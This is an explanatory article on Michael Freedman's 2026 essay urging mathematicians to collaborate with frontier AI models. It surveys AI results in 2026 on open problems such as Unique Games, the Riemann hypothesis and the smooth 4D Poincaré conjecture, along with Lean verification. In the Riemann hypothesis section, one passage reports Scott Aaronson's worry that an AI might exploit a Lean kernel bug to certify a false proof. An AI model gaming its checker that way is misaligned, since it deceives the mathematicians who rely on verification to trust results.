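# Michael Freedman's essay "Mathematicians: Let's Surf This Wave"

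## The essay, its author and the state of AI mathematics in November 2026

*Mathematicians: Let's Surf This Wave* is a short essay by the American topologist Michael Freedman, published on 14 November 2026 on LessWrong, a community blog about reasoning and artificial intelligence. Freedman asks mathematicians to learn all they can from frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models), spend their own effort on the hardest problems, and share their ideas openly with the models. He asks the companies that build AI to create a shared workspace where the models store those ideas, pass them on to other mathematicians who could use them, and credit the people they came from.

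Freedman argues that frontier models are competent in every field of mathematics and will keep improving, so someone with a favourite unsolved problem should learn as much as possible about it from the models and push them until they get stuck. If a model solves the problem outright, he considers the problem not hard enough. He thinks the models are now better suited than people to "loose ends", his term for the smaller unfinished questions around a problem, and that people should turn to the central questions of their fields. The risk is that a person can think about a very hard problem for years and have nothing to show for it. Freedman's remedy is the shared workspace, where a mathematician would contribute a workable idea without writing a full paper, accept that others may scoop it (publish the result first), and get back a record of how useful the idea proved, perhaps even a score to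 show a tenure committee. He names the Andrews–Curtis conjecture, the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, the Riemann hypothesis and P versus NP as the most intractable problems. The rest of the essay is more speculative. Freedman suggests that AI might allow "bulk math", the study of a large family of similar statements at once. He suspects that most true statements have proofs, because of the variety of proofs in a large OpenAI release of 6 October. He does not know whether AI systems can jump to a new idea, or how people do it. The essay ends by repeating the two requests.

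On the day it appeared, the post had 6 points from readers and no comments, and it seems to have received no press coverage afterwards. The essay is interesting because of who wrote it and when. Freedman is one of the best-known topologists alive, and he was writing five weeks after the 6 October release and six days before the news that Anthropic's models had proved one of his four problems. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) passed on that news in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis*.

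### Freedman and Logical Intelligence

Topology studies the properties of a shape that survive stretching and bending. Freedman's best-known theorem, from 1982, is about the four-dimensional sphere, which has two more dimensions than the ordinary sphere. He proved that if a closed four-dimensional space has the same coarse features as this sphere (topologists call the two "homotopy equivalent"), then it is topologically the same as the sphere. This means that a continuous, reversible matching pairs the points of one with the points of the other. His proof of this result, the topological Poincaré conjecture in dimension four, won him the Fields Medal, the most prestigious prize in mathematics, in 1986. The smooth version of the conjecture, in which the matching must also have no creases, stayed open and is the one on his list.

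Freedman joined Microsoft Research in 1997 and became director of Station Q, Microsoft's quantum computing laboratory, in 2005. By 2023 he had moved to Harvard's Center of Mathematical Sciences and Applications, which the essay's byline abbreviates as "CMSA".

The byline gives Freedman a second affiliation, the AI company Logical Intelligence. The company listed him as its Chief of Mathematics in the press release that announced Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, as chair of its research board. The mathematician Kevin Buzzard (2026), in *Human mathematicians are being outcounterexampled*, gives his title as Chief Science Officer. The company's business is automated proof, mostly for software. It says that its AI agent Aleph writes mathematical proofs that code is correct, and that another agent, Noa, audits code for vulnerabilities. It is also developing its own model. Aleph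 works on pure mathematics too. Logical Intelligence reports that Aleph, paired with OpenAI's GPT-5.2, proved 668 of 672 problems from more than fifty years of the Putnam competition, an exam for North American undergraduates on which the median score is usually two points or fewer out of 120.

So Freedman has a commercial interest in what he recommends. A company that sells automated proof gains when mathematicians make AI part of their daily work, and a library of human research ideas that doubles as training data would be valuable to anyone who trains such systems. But he addresses his request to "the large AI companies", never mentions Aleph, and gives his affiliation in the byline, though without explaining what the company sells. The interest matters most for his proposal that mathematicians let companies train on everything they type, and much less for his remarks on truth and provability,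 which can be judged on their merits.

### Proofs, open problems and Lean

A proof is an argument that starts from agreed assumptions (axioms) and reaches its conclusion by steps that each follow from what came before. An open problem is a precise mathematical question that nobody has yet answered with a proof. Other evidence does not settle it, because a pattern that holds in the first billion cases may still fail in the next one. A single case that breaks the pattern, called a counterexample, refutes the general claim.

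A small example shows how a proof is written on paper and how it is written for a computer. The claim is that the square of an odd number is odd. A whole number n is odd if n = 2k + 1 for some whole number k. Squaring gives n² = 4k² + 4k + 1 = 2(2k² + 2k) + 1. Since 2k² + 2k is also a whole number, the square of every odd number is odd.

In *Lean* (2026), Leonardo de Moura uses this theorem to introduce Lean, the programming language he created. A user writes the definition of "odd", the claim and the steps of the argument as code. A small core program, the kernel, then checks every step and rejects the proof if one of them does not follow. Rewriting a statement and its proof in such a language is called formalization. The check is the same no matter who found the proof, or how, which is why Lean has become so important for AI. The kernel will catch a false step even in an argument hundreds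 of pages long from a model with a record of confident mistakes. Mathematicians already needed a way to check each other's proofs. Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes a "trust bottleneck", since no researcher can check everything that other people have proved. Lean dates from 2013, and its users have built a large library of formalized mathematics, which later proofs can cite.

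Lean checks that the proof establishes the statement as coded, but a person has to read the code to judge whether it means the same as the English sentence. Suppose someone mistakenly defined n as odd whenever n = k + 1 for some whole number k from 0 upward. Every positive whole number would then count as odd, and Lean would accept a valid proof that 4 is odd.

### From First Proof to Navier–Stokes

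In February 2026 a group of mathematicians set AI developers a challenge called First Proof, which consisted of ten research-level problems that the organizers had already solved. Some of the problems had been open for years before that. OpenAI tried an internal model on all ten, and in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) the company judged that at least five of the attempts were probably correct. It had also believed its answer to the second problem was correct, but changed its mind after reading the organizers' commentary and other people's analysis. Staff helped the model by sometimes suggesting that it retry a promising strategy, and for some problems they picked the best of several attempts. In June, thirty mathematicians met at Harvard to grade the answers from a second round. Answers to seven of the ten problems got a passing grade across four AI systems, according to Johnson in *For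 centuries, math has been a human endeavor*.

By then AI had also solved a famous open problem, which is to find how many pairs among n points on a flat sheet can lie exactly one unit apart. Points spaced one unit apart in a row give n − 1 pairs, and a square grid gives about 2n. Paul Erdős, the Hungarian mathematician who posed the problem in 1946, found that a rescaled grid does slightly better, giving n raised to the power 1 + C/log log n, where C is a constant. As n grows, C/log log n shrinks very slowly towards zero. Erdős conjectured that no arrangement could keep the exponent above 1 by a fixed amount. On 20 May OpenAI (2026) announced that an internal model had found arrangements that do, for infinitely many values of n. Will Sawin of Princeton then showed that the fixed amount can be 0.014, which is enough to give more pairs than Erdős's grid when n is very large.

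The construction starts from the number system behind Erdős's grid, the Gaussian integers (numbers a + bi, where a and b are whole and i is the square root of −1), and replaces it with larger systems that have more symmetries. Specialists in algebraic number theory knew those systems well but were surprised to see them apply to a question about points in a plane. OpenAI had not trained the model specifically for mathematics or aimed it at this problem in particular. Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI* (2026) describes the question as simple to explain and mathematically deep, which few of Erdős's thousands of questions are. External mathematicians checked the proof and wrote a companion paper. Buzzard, who has long argued that mathematicians should use Lean, wanted to know whether anyone had formalized the proof, and nobody had. Within a week, and months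 before he wrote his essay, Freedman emailed him about Logical Intelligence's system. Logical Intelligence's *Aleph Prover Formalized Planar Unit Problem Disprove* (2026) records the company's announcement on 28 May that Aleph had formalized the proof.

On 1 August, OpenAI published ten more results in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, all on problems where there had been no progress on the main question for at least a decade. They include new upper bounds on how densely spheres can pack in high dimensions and the first construction of a non-sofic group, which is roughly a system of symmetries that finite systems cannot approximate. OpenAI said the model output used to find all ten solutions would cost about $2,000 at its commercial rates. People prepared the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model then formalized each argument in Lean.

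On 8 September OpenAI announced that 10,000 AI agents, directed by its mathematicians, had resolved the Navier–Stokes problem, one of six remaining Millennium Prize Problems, each carrying a $1 million award. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move. Scientific American explains that the result shows the equations sometimes "blow up", giving a fluid infinite speed at some points, which cannot happen in nature. Quanta Magazine reports that the proof passed a check in Lean. Nobody disputed the theorem, but a quarrel over credit broke out at once. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had taken up the problem after learning that he and a colleague, Levent Alpöge, were using a specific method on a related one. OpenAI denied it. Freedman's workspace is meant to record where such ideas come from.

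### The release of 6 October

Four weeks later OpenAI published 722 manuscripts in a single day, all produced by an unreleased internal model. According to TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026), the company sorted them into 372 groups, each about one open problem or a closely related set, and said it had given the model about 4,000 problems. That is a success rate of roughly 9%. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, find it "insanely impressive" but note that OpenAI had earlier announced a rate of 45%. The two figures need not conflict, since the rate depends heavily on which problems are included.

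"Result" covers several things here. OpenAI claims a full solution for 63% of the 372 problems, or about 234 of them, and a solution of special cases for another 27%, or about 100. The remaining tenth falls short of both. By the count of Leech and colleagues, 78 of the results are counterexamples. The proportion matters because people sometimes suspect AI of winning by search: a machine that tries enough candidates may stumble on a case that breaks a conjecture, whereas a general proof has to cover infinitely many cases with one argument. At 21% of the total, counterexamples cannot account for most of the release. (Nor is every counterexample a product of brute search, as the unit-distance result had shown in May.)

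The cost per result was low. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* puts the average at the computing power of roughly three hours of ChatGPT Pro, the company's premium service. Leech and colleagues convert this, very roughly, into $100 to $1,000 per result. Dent (2026) reports in *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* that most of the results came from one prompt to one agent. By comparison, the company had spent millions of dollars on computing for Navier–Stokes. At least one of the new results, a 199-page partial result towards the Riemann hypothesis, presumably also cost much more than the average, since OpenAI says it obtained that one in another way.

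One manuscript concerns Hilbert's tenth problem, which asks for a method to decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution. Mathematicians have known since 1970 that no algorithm can do this for solutions in whole numbers, and the manuscript argues that none can for fractions either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), a catalogue on the computer scientist Lance Fortnow's website, lists 40 groups of results in theoretical computer science and 37 in combinatorics. These include a proof that five colours are not enough to colour the plane so that any two points one unit apart differ in colour, and a method for multiplying large matrices in a number of steps that grows no faster than about the 9/4 power of their width. Leech and colleagues count solutions or partial solutions to 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics, as ranked by AI systems.

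The Lean code is the best evidence of how much of this work is right. Leech and colleagues put the share with a complete Lean certificate at 42%. Quanta Magazine's *Transformation*, in its dispatch of 9 October, applies the same percentage to the papers and adds that it was climbing. A false step in these arguments is very unlikely, but the code may not state the right theorem. Johan Commelin, who directs the initiative behind Lean's mathematical library, told Quanta that some of the formalizations appeared to prove weaker statements than the papers claimed, or only parts of them, though he had not confirmed this himself. A handful of the Lean statements also had technical faults, which were easy to fix. The risk of a wrong statement varies with its length. The statement of the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis takes up nine lines and relies on a definition already in the library,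 so a reader can check it in minutes however long the proof is. Other statements take longer to check, and Leech and colleagues write that, as of 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems.

OpenAI warned in the repository that some of the manuscripts without Lean code "could have issues". Within a day it withdrew three of these, all in algebraic geometry, because of a sign error, leaving 719 manuscripts in the release. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) explains that the error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and that the other two depended on a construction from it. Such dependence is common in the release. The manuscript on Hilbert's tenth problem, for instance, relies on two other new results from the collection that nobody had confirmed by 10 October. By that date OpenAI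 had also repaired 14 other proofs, a number that Leech and colleagues consider normal for mathematics at this level. Three withdrawals and 14 repairs out of 722 is a low rate, but it comes from the first four days of reading, and Quanta expected the full assessment to take months if not years.

Experts complained about the writing as well as the correctness of the papers. Mihalis Dafermos, a Princeton specialist in the mathematics of black holes, told Quanta Magazine that he could not point to a specific flaw in several papers in his area because they were too sketchy for a person to verify. Chaim Goodman-Strauss of the Museum of Mathematics found novel ideas in a paper on three-dimensional tiles but called it "unnecessarily difficult to read". Jeremy Avigad, who directs an institute for computer-aided reasoning in mathematics, had no doubt that the release included major advances. Daniel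 Litt of the University of Toronto suggested treating the papers for now as something like "raw data". That seems about right for the manuscripts without Lean code, but it understates the value of those that have it, because their theorems are secure once someone has read the statement, even if the explanation is poor.

Mathematicians who wanted a better explanation could not ask the model for one, because OpenAI had not released it. In October the company said it was still working to do so responsibly. It published its prompts and summaries of the model's reasoning for only ten of the results.

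## Learning from the AI until it gets stuck

Freedman advises mathematicians to learn from the models and push them until they get stuck. The mathematician then looks for a personal angle on the problem, or varies it to get related problems that could serve as stepping stones, and leaves the loose ends to the AI.

Freedman calls the goal of the first stage "ideal preparation", the rare feeling of having all the relevant information at hand and needing only an idea. His procedure rests on four premises: that AI explanations can bring a person to this state, that there is a point where the AI stops and a person can go on, that other mathematicians will read any progress on a central problem, and that tidying up is no longer worth human time. The first premise holds up fairly well, at least for experts, but the other three are weaker.

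### Reading the Unique Games proof

One of the results in the 6 October release was a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, posed by the computer scientist Subhash Khot. It concerns puzzles made of many constraints, each linking two unknowns so that the value of one determines the value of the other. For example, three people might have to split into two teams so that no two of them are on the same team. For each pair, one person's team determines the other's, but no arrangement satisfies more than two of the three constraints. When some arrangement satisfies every constraint, a computer can find it easily by trying each value for one unknown and following the constraints from there. Khot conjectured that the puzzles become extremely hard when the best arrangement satisfies nearly all of the constraints but not every one. As Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026)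 explains, they stay hard even for someone willing to accept a poor approximation.

To prove this, one has to turn any instance of 3SAT, a standard problem about logical formulas that no known algorithm solves quickly, into one of these puzzles. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a catalogue of reusable ideas from the October release, describes what the AI proof achieves for any two small numbers, ε and δ. If some choice of true and false values makes the formula true, then some arrangement satisfies at least a fraction 1 − ε of the puzzle's constraints (completeness). If no choice does, then no arrangement satisfies more than a fraction δ of them (soundness). With both numbers at 0.01, any fast way to tell a puzzle that is at least 99% satisfiable from one that is at most 1% satisfiable would also solve 3SAT quickly.

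Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist, has worked towards a proof for as long as her husband, Scott Aaronson, has known her. In *The Mathocalypse*, Aaronson (2026) published some of the texts she sent him on the night of the release. She called the paper "so horribly written that it's impossible to read it without AI help". It relied on earlier work without explaining how that work could apply despite known impossibility results, and many of its citations were irrelevant or confusing. She most needed a clear statement of what the central gadget does. (A gadget is a component that the conversion uses repeatedly to turn pieces of one problem into pieces of another.) She asked OpenAI's Astra model for reasonable completeness and soundness claims for the gadget, and Astra put them together from claims all over the paper.

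By the end of the night she had a good idea of what was new. The proof uses an unfamiliar code, where a code is a redundant way of writing a value so that a few spot checks can expose errors. This one has a strange recursive construction and is neither the "long code" nor the "short code" that specialists know. She had also noticed that the paper proves the conjecture's main applications without relying on the conjecture.

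That is a lot to get from a nearly unreadable paper in one evening, and it supports Freedman's first premise. But Moshkovitz knew that the gadget must come with two claims, and she could judge whether the answers were reasonable. A newcomer would not have known what to ask. Lean would not have helped her judge the answers, because its kernel had checked the theorem and not Astra's summary of the argument, so her own knowledge was the only safeguard. She was still some way from understanding the proof. Aaronson wrote the next day that humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs in the release.

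Better explanations followed quickly. Gasarch (2026), in *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*, reports that his co-blogger Lance Fortnow asked Claude for a better-written version of the Unique Games proof and got one, and wonders why OpenAI had not done the same. *What the Machine Invented* also identifies the new idea in the proof. In 2018 three researchers had proposed giving the gadget a more complicated, higher-degree test, but could not fit it into the rest of the argument. The AI proof keeps the simpler degree-two test and changes its random noise so that an existing theorem applies without modification. With this explanation, a specialist who remembers the 2018 attempt can see where to start reading.

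The models are also good at bringing in mathematics from elsewhere. *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* (2026), a paper on the limits of simple circuits, describes using AI to find a published theorem that strengthened a result by other researchers, and writing to tell them. Roman Sauer describes a more striking case in Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), a collection of mathematicians' responses to the October release. A favourite trick of his replaces a geometric space with an object from ergodic theory (the study of long-run average behaviour). OpenAI's solutions used this trick on two problems that, in his view, "could not be farther apart".

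Explanation may matter most on the hardest problems. *AI has its own style in mathematical proving* (2026) cites earlier findings that AI proofs are wordy and prefer procedure and algebra to geometric and structural insight. In its own comparison, based on Euclid's *Elements*, AI and human proofs were more likely to diverge on propositions with more complex proofs. This fits Moshkovitz's experience, but it is only a hint, because Euclid's geometry is very different from current research.

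### The rule that cannot fail

Models still often get stuck. About nine in ten of the problems that OpenAI gave its model before the October release led to no published result. In some cases, people supplied the next step. In *Nonlinear lower-tail large deviations at criticality* (2026), a probability paper, the authors worked with ChatGPT on an optimization problem about networks without triangles and suggested adding another set of constraints. With "a lot of encouragement", ChatGPT then used numerical tools and rules of thumb to find the functions needed to certify the answer, and proved the resulting theorem. For one of the two proofs in *Two ReLU Layers is All You Need* (2026), a paper on neural networks, people devised the overall strategy, while AI proved one key lemma and found the main device for another. But the paper's authors knew of two other groups that had proved the same theorem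 at about the same time, so a good strategy may not give anyone much of a lead.

Freedman's rule is that if the models solve a problem on their own, "it was not hard enough". No result could refute this, because "hard enough" just means that the model has failed so far. The Riemann hypothesis was on Freedman's own list of the most intractable problems, but six days later it no longer counted as hard enough under his rule.

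The rule makes more sense as advice to try a model first, which takes hours and may save years. Anyone choosing a problem today should do this. But the test's reliability depends on how good the model is. Xiaolei Wu, another of the mathematicians who wrote to Proofs and Prompts, had tried many times with ChatGPT to settle whether Thompson's group F, a famous infinite group, is amenable (roughly, whether one can average fairly over all its elements). By Freedman's standard, the problem had passed the test. Then OpenAI's unreleased model showed that the group is not amenable. Wu guessed that he had lacked the newest model or enough computing power. Mathematicians outside the AI companies can't tell whether an unreleased model could solve a problem that the publicly available ones can't.

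Experts have also been poor at predicting where models will stop. In January 2026, Daniel Litt put the models at "about the level of a contest problem". The Algorithmic Bridge's *The month AI conquered math* calls that view obsolete by May. Also in January, Gasarch thought a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture was 10 to 20 years away.

Meanwhile, the supply of open problems is shrinking fast. In *Quantifying the mathocalypse*, the LessWrong author djbinder (2026) wrote on 2 December that AI systems, or people with heavy help from them, had solved dozens of open problems in the previous few months, and that this was unprecedented in the history of science.

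Many of the solved problems were central. The October release included full or partial solutions to 90 of the problems in ProofAtlas' *Top 500 Open Math Problems* (2026), or 18% of the list. Language models ranked the problems by comparing them in pairs on criteria such as significance, reach across fields and fame.

Suppose, for illustration, that a fifth of the remaining central problems were solved every six months. Out of 100 such problems, 64 would still be open after one year, and about eleven after a five-year doctorate. The true number left open could be much higher, because the remaining problems are presumably harder than the solved ones, or lower, because the models keep improving. Either way, a student who picks a central problem because today's models cannot solve it has little reason to expect that models will still be unable to solve it when the thesis is due.

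Working on stepping stones would leave mathematicians a narrower job than the one Freedman describes. A result on a useful variant stands even if the main problem is solved later. But once somebody has stated the variant precisely, it looks very much like a loose end, which is the kind of question Freedman wants to leave to the AI. The person's part is then mostly to choose the variant. That is real work, and Nicholas Williams made a similar point when he told Proofs and Prompts that mathematicians also have to think about what the good conjectures should be.

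An AI solution also doesn't always mean that a person should move on. Moshkovitz still thinks there may be a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture that uses the "half space code", which she considers natural. For her, the AI proof settles whether the conjecture is true but leaves open whether there is a good reason for it. Under Freedman's rule, she would drop the problem even though she now has a new question about it.

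### Who reads progress on a central problem

Freedman used to tell graduate students that if they made any progress on the central problem of their field, other people would have to read it. That was sound advice when such progress was rare. After 6 October, Henry Wilton counted at least thirteen results in the release that he cared a lot about, and told Proofs and Prompts that it would take months to check and digest them. That leaves him less time to read a student's partial result.

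People still read full solutions to central problems immediately, even when the writing is terrible, as Moshkovitz's evening showed. But some are too long for anyone to read in full. The Economist's *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* (2026) describes many AI proofs as too big for people to digest. *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) puts the Lean certificate for OpenAI's Navier–Stokes result at about 230,000 lines, and Aaronson gives 17.4 million for the Riemann hypothesis. Reading the longer one at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 600 days. Mathematicians will cite theorems like these long before they understand the arguments.

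A student is likely to make only partial progress, which loses much of its interest once a full solution exists. When rumours spread in September that OpenAI had proved the Unique Games Conjecture, three computer scientists rushed to publish a milestone result of their own. So Freedman's old advice holds only while the problem stays open, and nobody knows how long that will be.

### Simplifying and explaining AI proofs

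Freedman is probably right about loose ends in the narrow sense. The website Left to Solve offers 57,410 open problems to anyone with an AI agent, 1,939 of them already stated in Lean, and uses a proof checker to determine whether an answer counts. Its front page at one point showed 75 agents working on 71 problems, so a person looking for a small question to answer was competing with many AI agents.

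Tidying up also includes making proofs shorter and clearer, as several people have done for the Komlós conjecture. Given any collection of vectors (lists of coordinates) of length at most 1, the conjecture says that we can put a plus or minus sign in front of each so that every coordinate of their sum lies between −K and K. Here K is a fixed number that does not grow with the number of vectors or coordinates. *Proving the Komlós conjecture slowly* (2026) recounts what happened after the first proof, which came from work with an AI research agent called Odin. That proof was technical, used heavy machinery and gave a K of about 7.5. Akbas and Sra, again with AI assistance, lowered this to about 6.9. Much of the machinery then turned out to be unnecessary for anyone who does not need the best constant, and Bandeira wrote up a simpler version. Karingula and Lovett found an elementary proof, which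 is the one the paper presents. Bansal explained a third, algorithmic proof and how it differs from earlier attempts.

None of this was needed to prove the conjecture, but it showed which parts of the first proof matter and which only improve the constant. Anyone trying the method on another problem would want to know that first. The Decoder reports in *AI keeps cracking unsolved math problems and mathematicians have mixed feelings* that in May, people took only a week to adapt the technique behind OpenAI's unit-distance result and disprove another major conjecture. Aaronson expects that mathematicians could do all sorts of new things with the ideas in all 372 October results if they came to understand them.

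Simplifying a proof can also lead directly to a better theorem. One result in *Exhaustive Search Is Hard to Beat in Constant Depth* began as a long proof, found with ChatGPT, that its author considered hard to follow. Reworking it by hand produced a one-page proof of a stronger statement.

AI can do this kind of work too. *Monadically Dependent Graph Classes Have Almost Bounded Merge-Width* (2026) first proved its main result without AI. Its authors then gave several models a list of mathematical tools and asked for other proofs of two lemmas. The published proofs of both lemmas draw on the models' suggestions, which the authors adapted and wrote up themselves. For *Nonlinear lower-tail large deviations at criticality*, ChatGPT's proofreading showed that a human argument could be simpler, and a colleague helped the authors simplify a proof that ChatGPT had produced on its own.

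So simplifying a proof is not a skill that only people have. The reason for a person to do it anyway is that they end up understanding the proof, which Freedman's first stage requires. He praises "learning, interpreting, organizing knowledge" at the start of his essay, so it is odd that he then says so little in favor of tidying up proofs. The weakness in the argument for doing this work is that it may bring little reward. *Open Letter about the Mathathon*, a protest against a Caltech event where participants use AI to attack open problems, complains that mathematicians have to verify and explain AI companies' results without pay or credit.

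### What a beginner can do

Mathematicians used to learn their trade by tying up loose ends. A student answered a modest question near a big one and came away with techniques and a publication. Freedman's advice removes this stage by directing everyone to the central problems, where a beginner has the least to offer. The cryptographer Adi Shamir, whom Freedman quotes, gave up on P versus NP because he could not distinguish working on it from doing nothing. A student usually cannot spend years that way, though an established professor can.

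Mathematics can run short of fruitful problems even though it has infinitely many questions. The mathematician Terence Tao (2026) compares the situation to a country that runs short of drinking water while surrounded by ocean. Anyone can make up an open problem, such as finding some very distant digit of π, but most such problems are either too easy or too far beyond known methods to teach anything. Beginners need the fruitful problems, which Tao argues people are now using up faster than new ones appear.

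A student can still benefit from Freedman's first stage. The models can explain background at any level and at any hour, and a student can practise on solved problems without competing to be first. But Moshkovitz got good answers because she already knew what a proof of this kind had to contain, and it is unclear how someone learns that without years of working on smaller problems.

Explaining an AI proof might be a better apprenticeship than either loose ends or central problems. The theorem is already known to be true, the task has an end, and the student has to learn the techniques to finish it. A simpler proof is worth having even if a model could have found it. It is unclear whether this work would lead to a job. Henry Bradford told Proofs and Prompts that he fears bright young people may no longer have the incentives to spend years learning the craft, and he wants mathematicians to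 agree on a realistic path for those starting out.

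## The four unsolved problems he named and what became of them

Within three weeks of the essay, AI had proved the Riemann hypothesis and disproved the smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture, two of the four problems on Freedman's list. P versus NP is still open, although Anthropic and OpenAI have each proved a closely related statement. The Andrews–Curtis conjecture appears to be open too.

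### The Riemann hypothesis

Primes become rarer among larger numbers. There are 25 of them up to 100 but only 168 up to 1,000. Mathematicians have known since 1896 that near a large number x, about one number in ln x is prime, where ln is the natural logarithm. Near a million, that is about one in 14. Aaronson states the Riemann hypothesis in terms of chance. If each number x were prime with probability 1/ln x, independently of the others, the number of primes up to n would typically differ from its expected value by roughly √n. If the hypothesis is true, the number of actual primes, which are not random, differs from that expected value by hardly more than √n.

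Bernhard Riemann came to the hypothesis in 1859 through the zeta function, ζ(s) = 1 + 1/2ˢ + 1/3ˢ + 1/4ˢ + …, where s can be a complex number. The sum converges only when the real part of s is greater than 1, but the function extends in exactly one natural way to every other s except 1. Each point where the extended function equals zero adds an oscillation to the error in the estimated count of primes up to n, and if the zero has real part β, the oscillation's height is about n to the power β. All the zeros that matter have real parts between 0 and 1, and they come in pairs symmetric around 1/2, so the error is smallest if they all have real part exactly 1/2. Riemann thought this very probable, but put the proof aside after "some fleeting vain attempts".

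Computers later found trillions of zeros with real part 1/2 and none elsewhere, but this proves nothing about the rest. Before 2026, nobody could rule out zeros with real part above 0.999, or above any other fixed number below 1. Lipton (2021), in *Riemann Hypothesis*, discusses the difficulty using a theorem that Sergei Voronin proved in 1975. The theorem concerns the region where the real part lies between 1/2 and 1. Given a small disc there and any analytic (well-behaved) function with no zeros on it, the zeta function approximates that function as closely as one likes on a copy of the disc somewhere higher up in the region. A proof of the Riemann hypothesis must therefore show that the zeta function has no zeros in this region, even though it can approximate every such function there.

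The long partial result in the 6 October release excluded all zeros with real part above 7/8. This limits the error in the standard estimate of the number of primes up to n to about n to the power 7/8. For n = 10¹⁰⁰, the number of primes has 98 digits, and an error that large leaves fewer than a dozen of them correct, compared with nearly half under the full hypothesis. The partial result was still the first to improve on the trivial error by a fixed power of n, and in Aaronson's view it had most of the consequences that number theorists wanted from the full hypothesis.

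The full proof followed on 20 November, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that the company's models had proved the generalized Riemann hypothesis. It extends the Riemann hypothesis to a family of related functions, which govern, for instance, how evenly primes are distributed among the last digits 1, 3, 7 and 9. Vesti.az's *ИИ взялся за математическую загадку, которую не могли решить 167 лет*, relaying The New York Times, reports that the developers of Lean and its mathematical library independently checked and confirmed the proof, and that several other checking systems found no error.

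Aaronson did worry that a sufficiently motivated AI could probably exploit a bug in Lean's kernel to prove something false, since some past kernel bugs allowed proofs that 0 = 1. He saw no sign of that here, and noted that nobody had yet had to retract an AI result with a Lean certificate. The independent checks reduce the worry further. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved in late November, but this is little evidence against the proof, because the institute's rules require publication and then a two-year wait.

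In a comment on Aaronson's post, Noah Snyder linked to a hurried announcement about Alessandro Masullo and the generalized hypothesis, and suggested that a human might have proved it months before the AI did, in 2% of the pages. On the social network Mathstodon, theHigherGeometer (2026) described a "very serious proof attempt" of about a thousand pages that had so far held up under a review still in progress, and planned to read it instead of the "inscrutable" AI proof. If Masullo's proof is right, Masullo is the best recent example of someone following Freedman's advice to work on the hardest problems, though the AI announcement overshadowed that success on the day the public heard of it.

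### The smooth four-dimensional Poincaré conjecture

Freedman's 1982 theorem guarantees only a matching between a sphere-like space and the four-dimensional sphere that is continuous in both directions. The smooth conjecture says that if the space is itself smooth, there is a matching that is smooth in both directions, so that calculus works the same way on both sides. GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026) illustrates the difference with the function y = x³, which matches each point of a line with exactly one point of another line. The function is smooth, but its inverse, the cube root, is continuous without being smooth at zero, where it has a vertical tangent. The two lines are still smoothly equivalent, because the matching y = x is smooth in both directions. To disprove the conjecture, one has to find a smooth space that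 is topologically a sphere and show that no matching is smooth in both directions.

Such spaces, called exotic spheres, exist in some other dimensions. John Milnor found the first in dimension seven in 1956. Dimension four was harder because the usual methods break down there. In five or more dimensions, where Stephen Smale proved the topological conjecture in 1961, a topologist can simplify a space by pulling apart surfaces that cross unnecessarily, sliding one surface across a disc that spans two of the crossings. The disc must not cross itself, and in five dimensions a small nudge ensures this, since two flat sheets there usually miss each other. In four dimensions two sheets usually meet at a point, as two lines in a plane do, and removing one crossing tends to create another.

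Freedman repeated this process infinitely many times, stacking discs that were each meant to repair the crossings of the one before. He proved that the resulting tower is topologically the same as an ordinary thickened disc. But the limit of an infinite process can be continuous without being smooth, as when a curve gains finer and finer zigzags. His proof therefore produces a continuous matching but does not settle whether a smooth one exists.

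Freedman later tried to disprove the smooth conjecture himself in *Man and machine thinking about the smooth 4-dimensional Poincaré conjecture* (2009), written with Robert Gompf, Kim Morrison and Kevin Walker. Topologists had known of possible counterexamples for over thirty years but could not distinguish them from the ordinary sphere. Freedman and his coauthors proposed using Khovanov homology, which assigns to every knot an algebraic object from which one can compute a number called Rasmussen's s-invariant. If this number is not zero, the knot cannot be the edge of any smooth disc inside an ordinary four-dimensional ball.

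Their test starts with a suspect space and removes a small ball from it, which leaves a suspect ball whose boundary is an ordinary three-dimensional sphere. The next step is to find a knot in the boundary that is the edge of a smooth disc inside the suspect ball, and to compute s for that knot. Any value other than zero would show that the suspect ball is not the ordinary one, and so disprove the conjecture. The computations took a great deal of computing power. The group had finished two, and both gave zero, when Selman Akbulut proved that every candidate in the family they were about to study was an ordinary sphere. His paper appeared within days of theirs. The method was still sound, but it needed other candidates.

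Two of Freedman's three co-authors then helped to build a stronger tool. *The smooth 4d Poincaré conjecture is apparently false!* (Morrison 2026) describes the "lasagna modules" that Morrison, Walker and Paul Wedrich developed from Khovanov homology. One cuts some small balls out of a four-dimensional space and draws a surface in what remains. The surface meets the boundary of each ball in closed loops, and one labels the ball with an element of the Khovanov homology of those loops. The module consists of all combinations of these labelled surfaces, with rules for when two of the surfaces count as the same. It depends only on the space's smooth structure.

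OpenAI's main paper of 4 December uses these modules. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI Says Its AI Disproved the Smooth 4D Poincaré Conjecture*, explains that the 177-page paper builds new spaces from pairs of knots. The ordinary sphere has a one-dimensional module, while each new space has an infinite-dimensional one. Smoothly equivalent spaces must have modules of the same dimension, so the new spaces are exotic.

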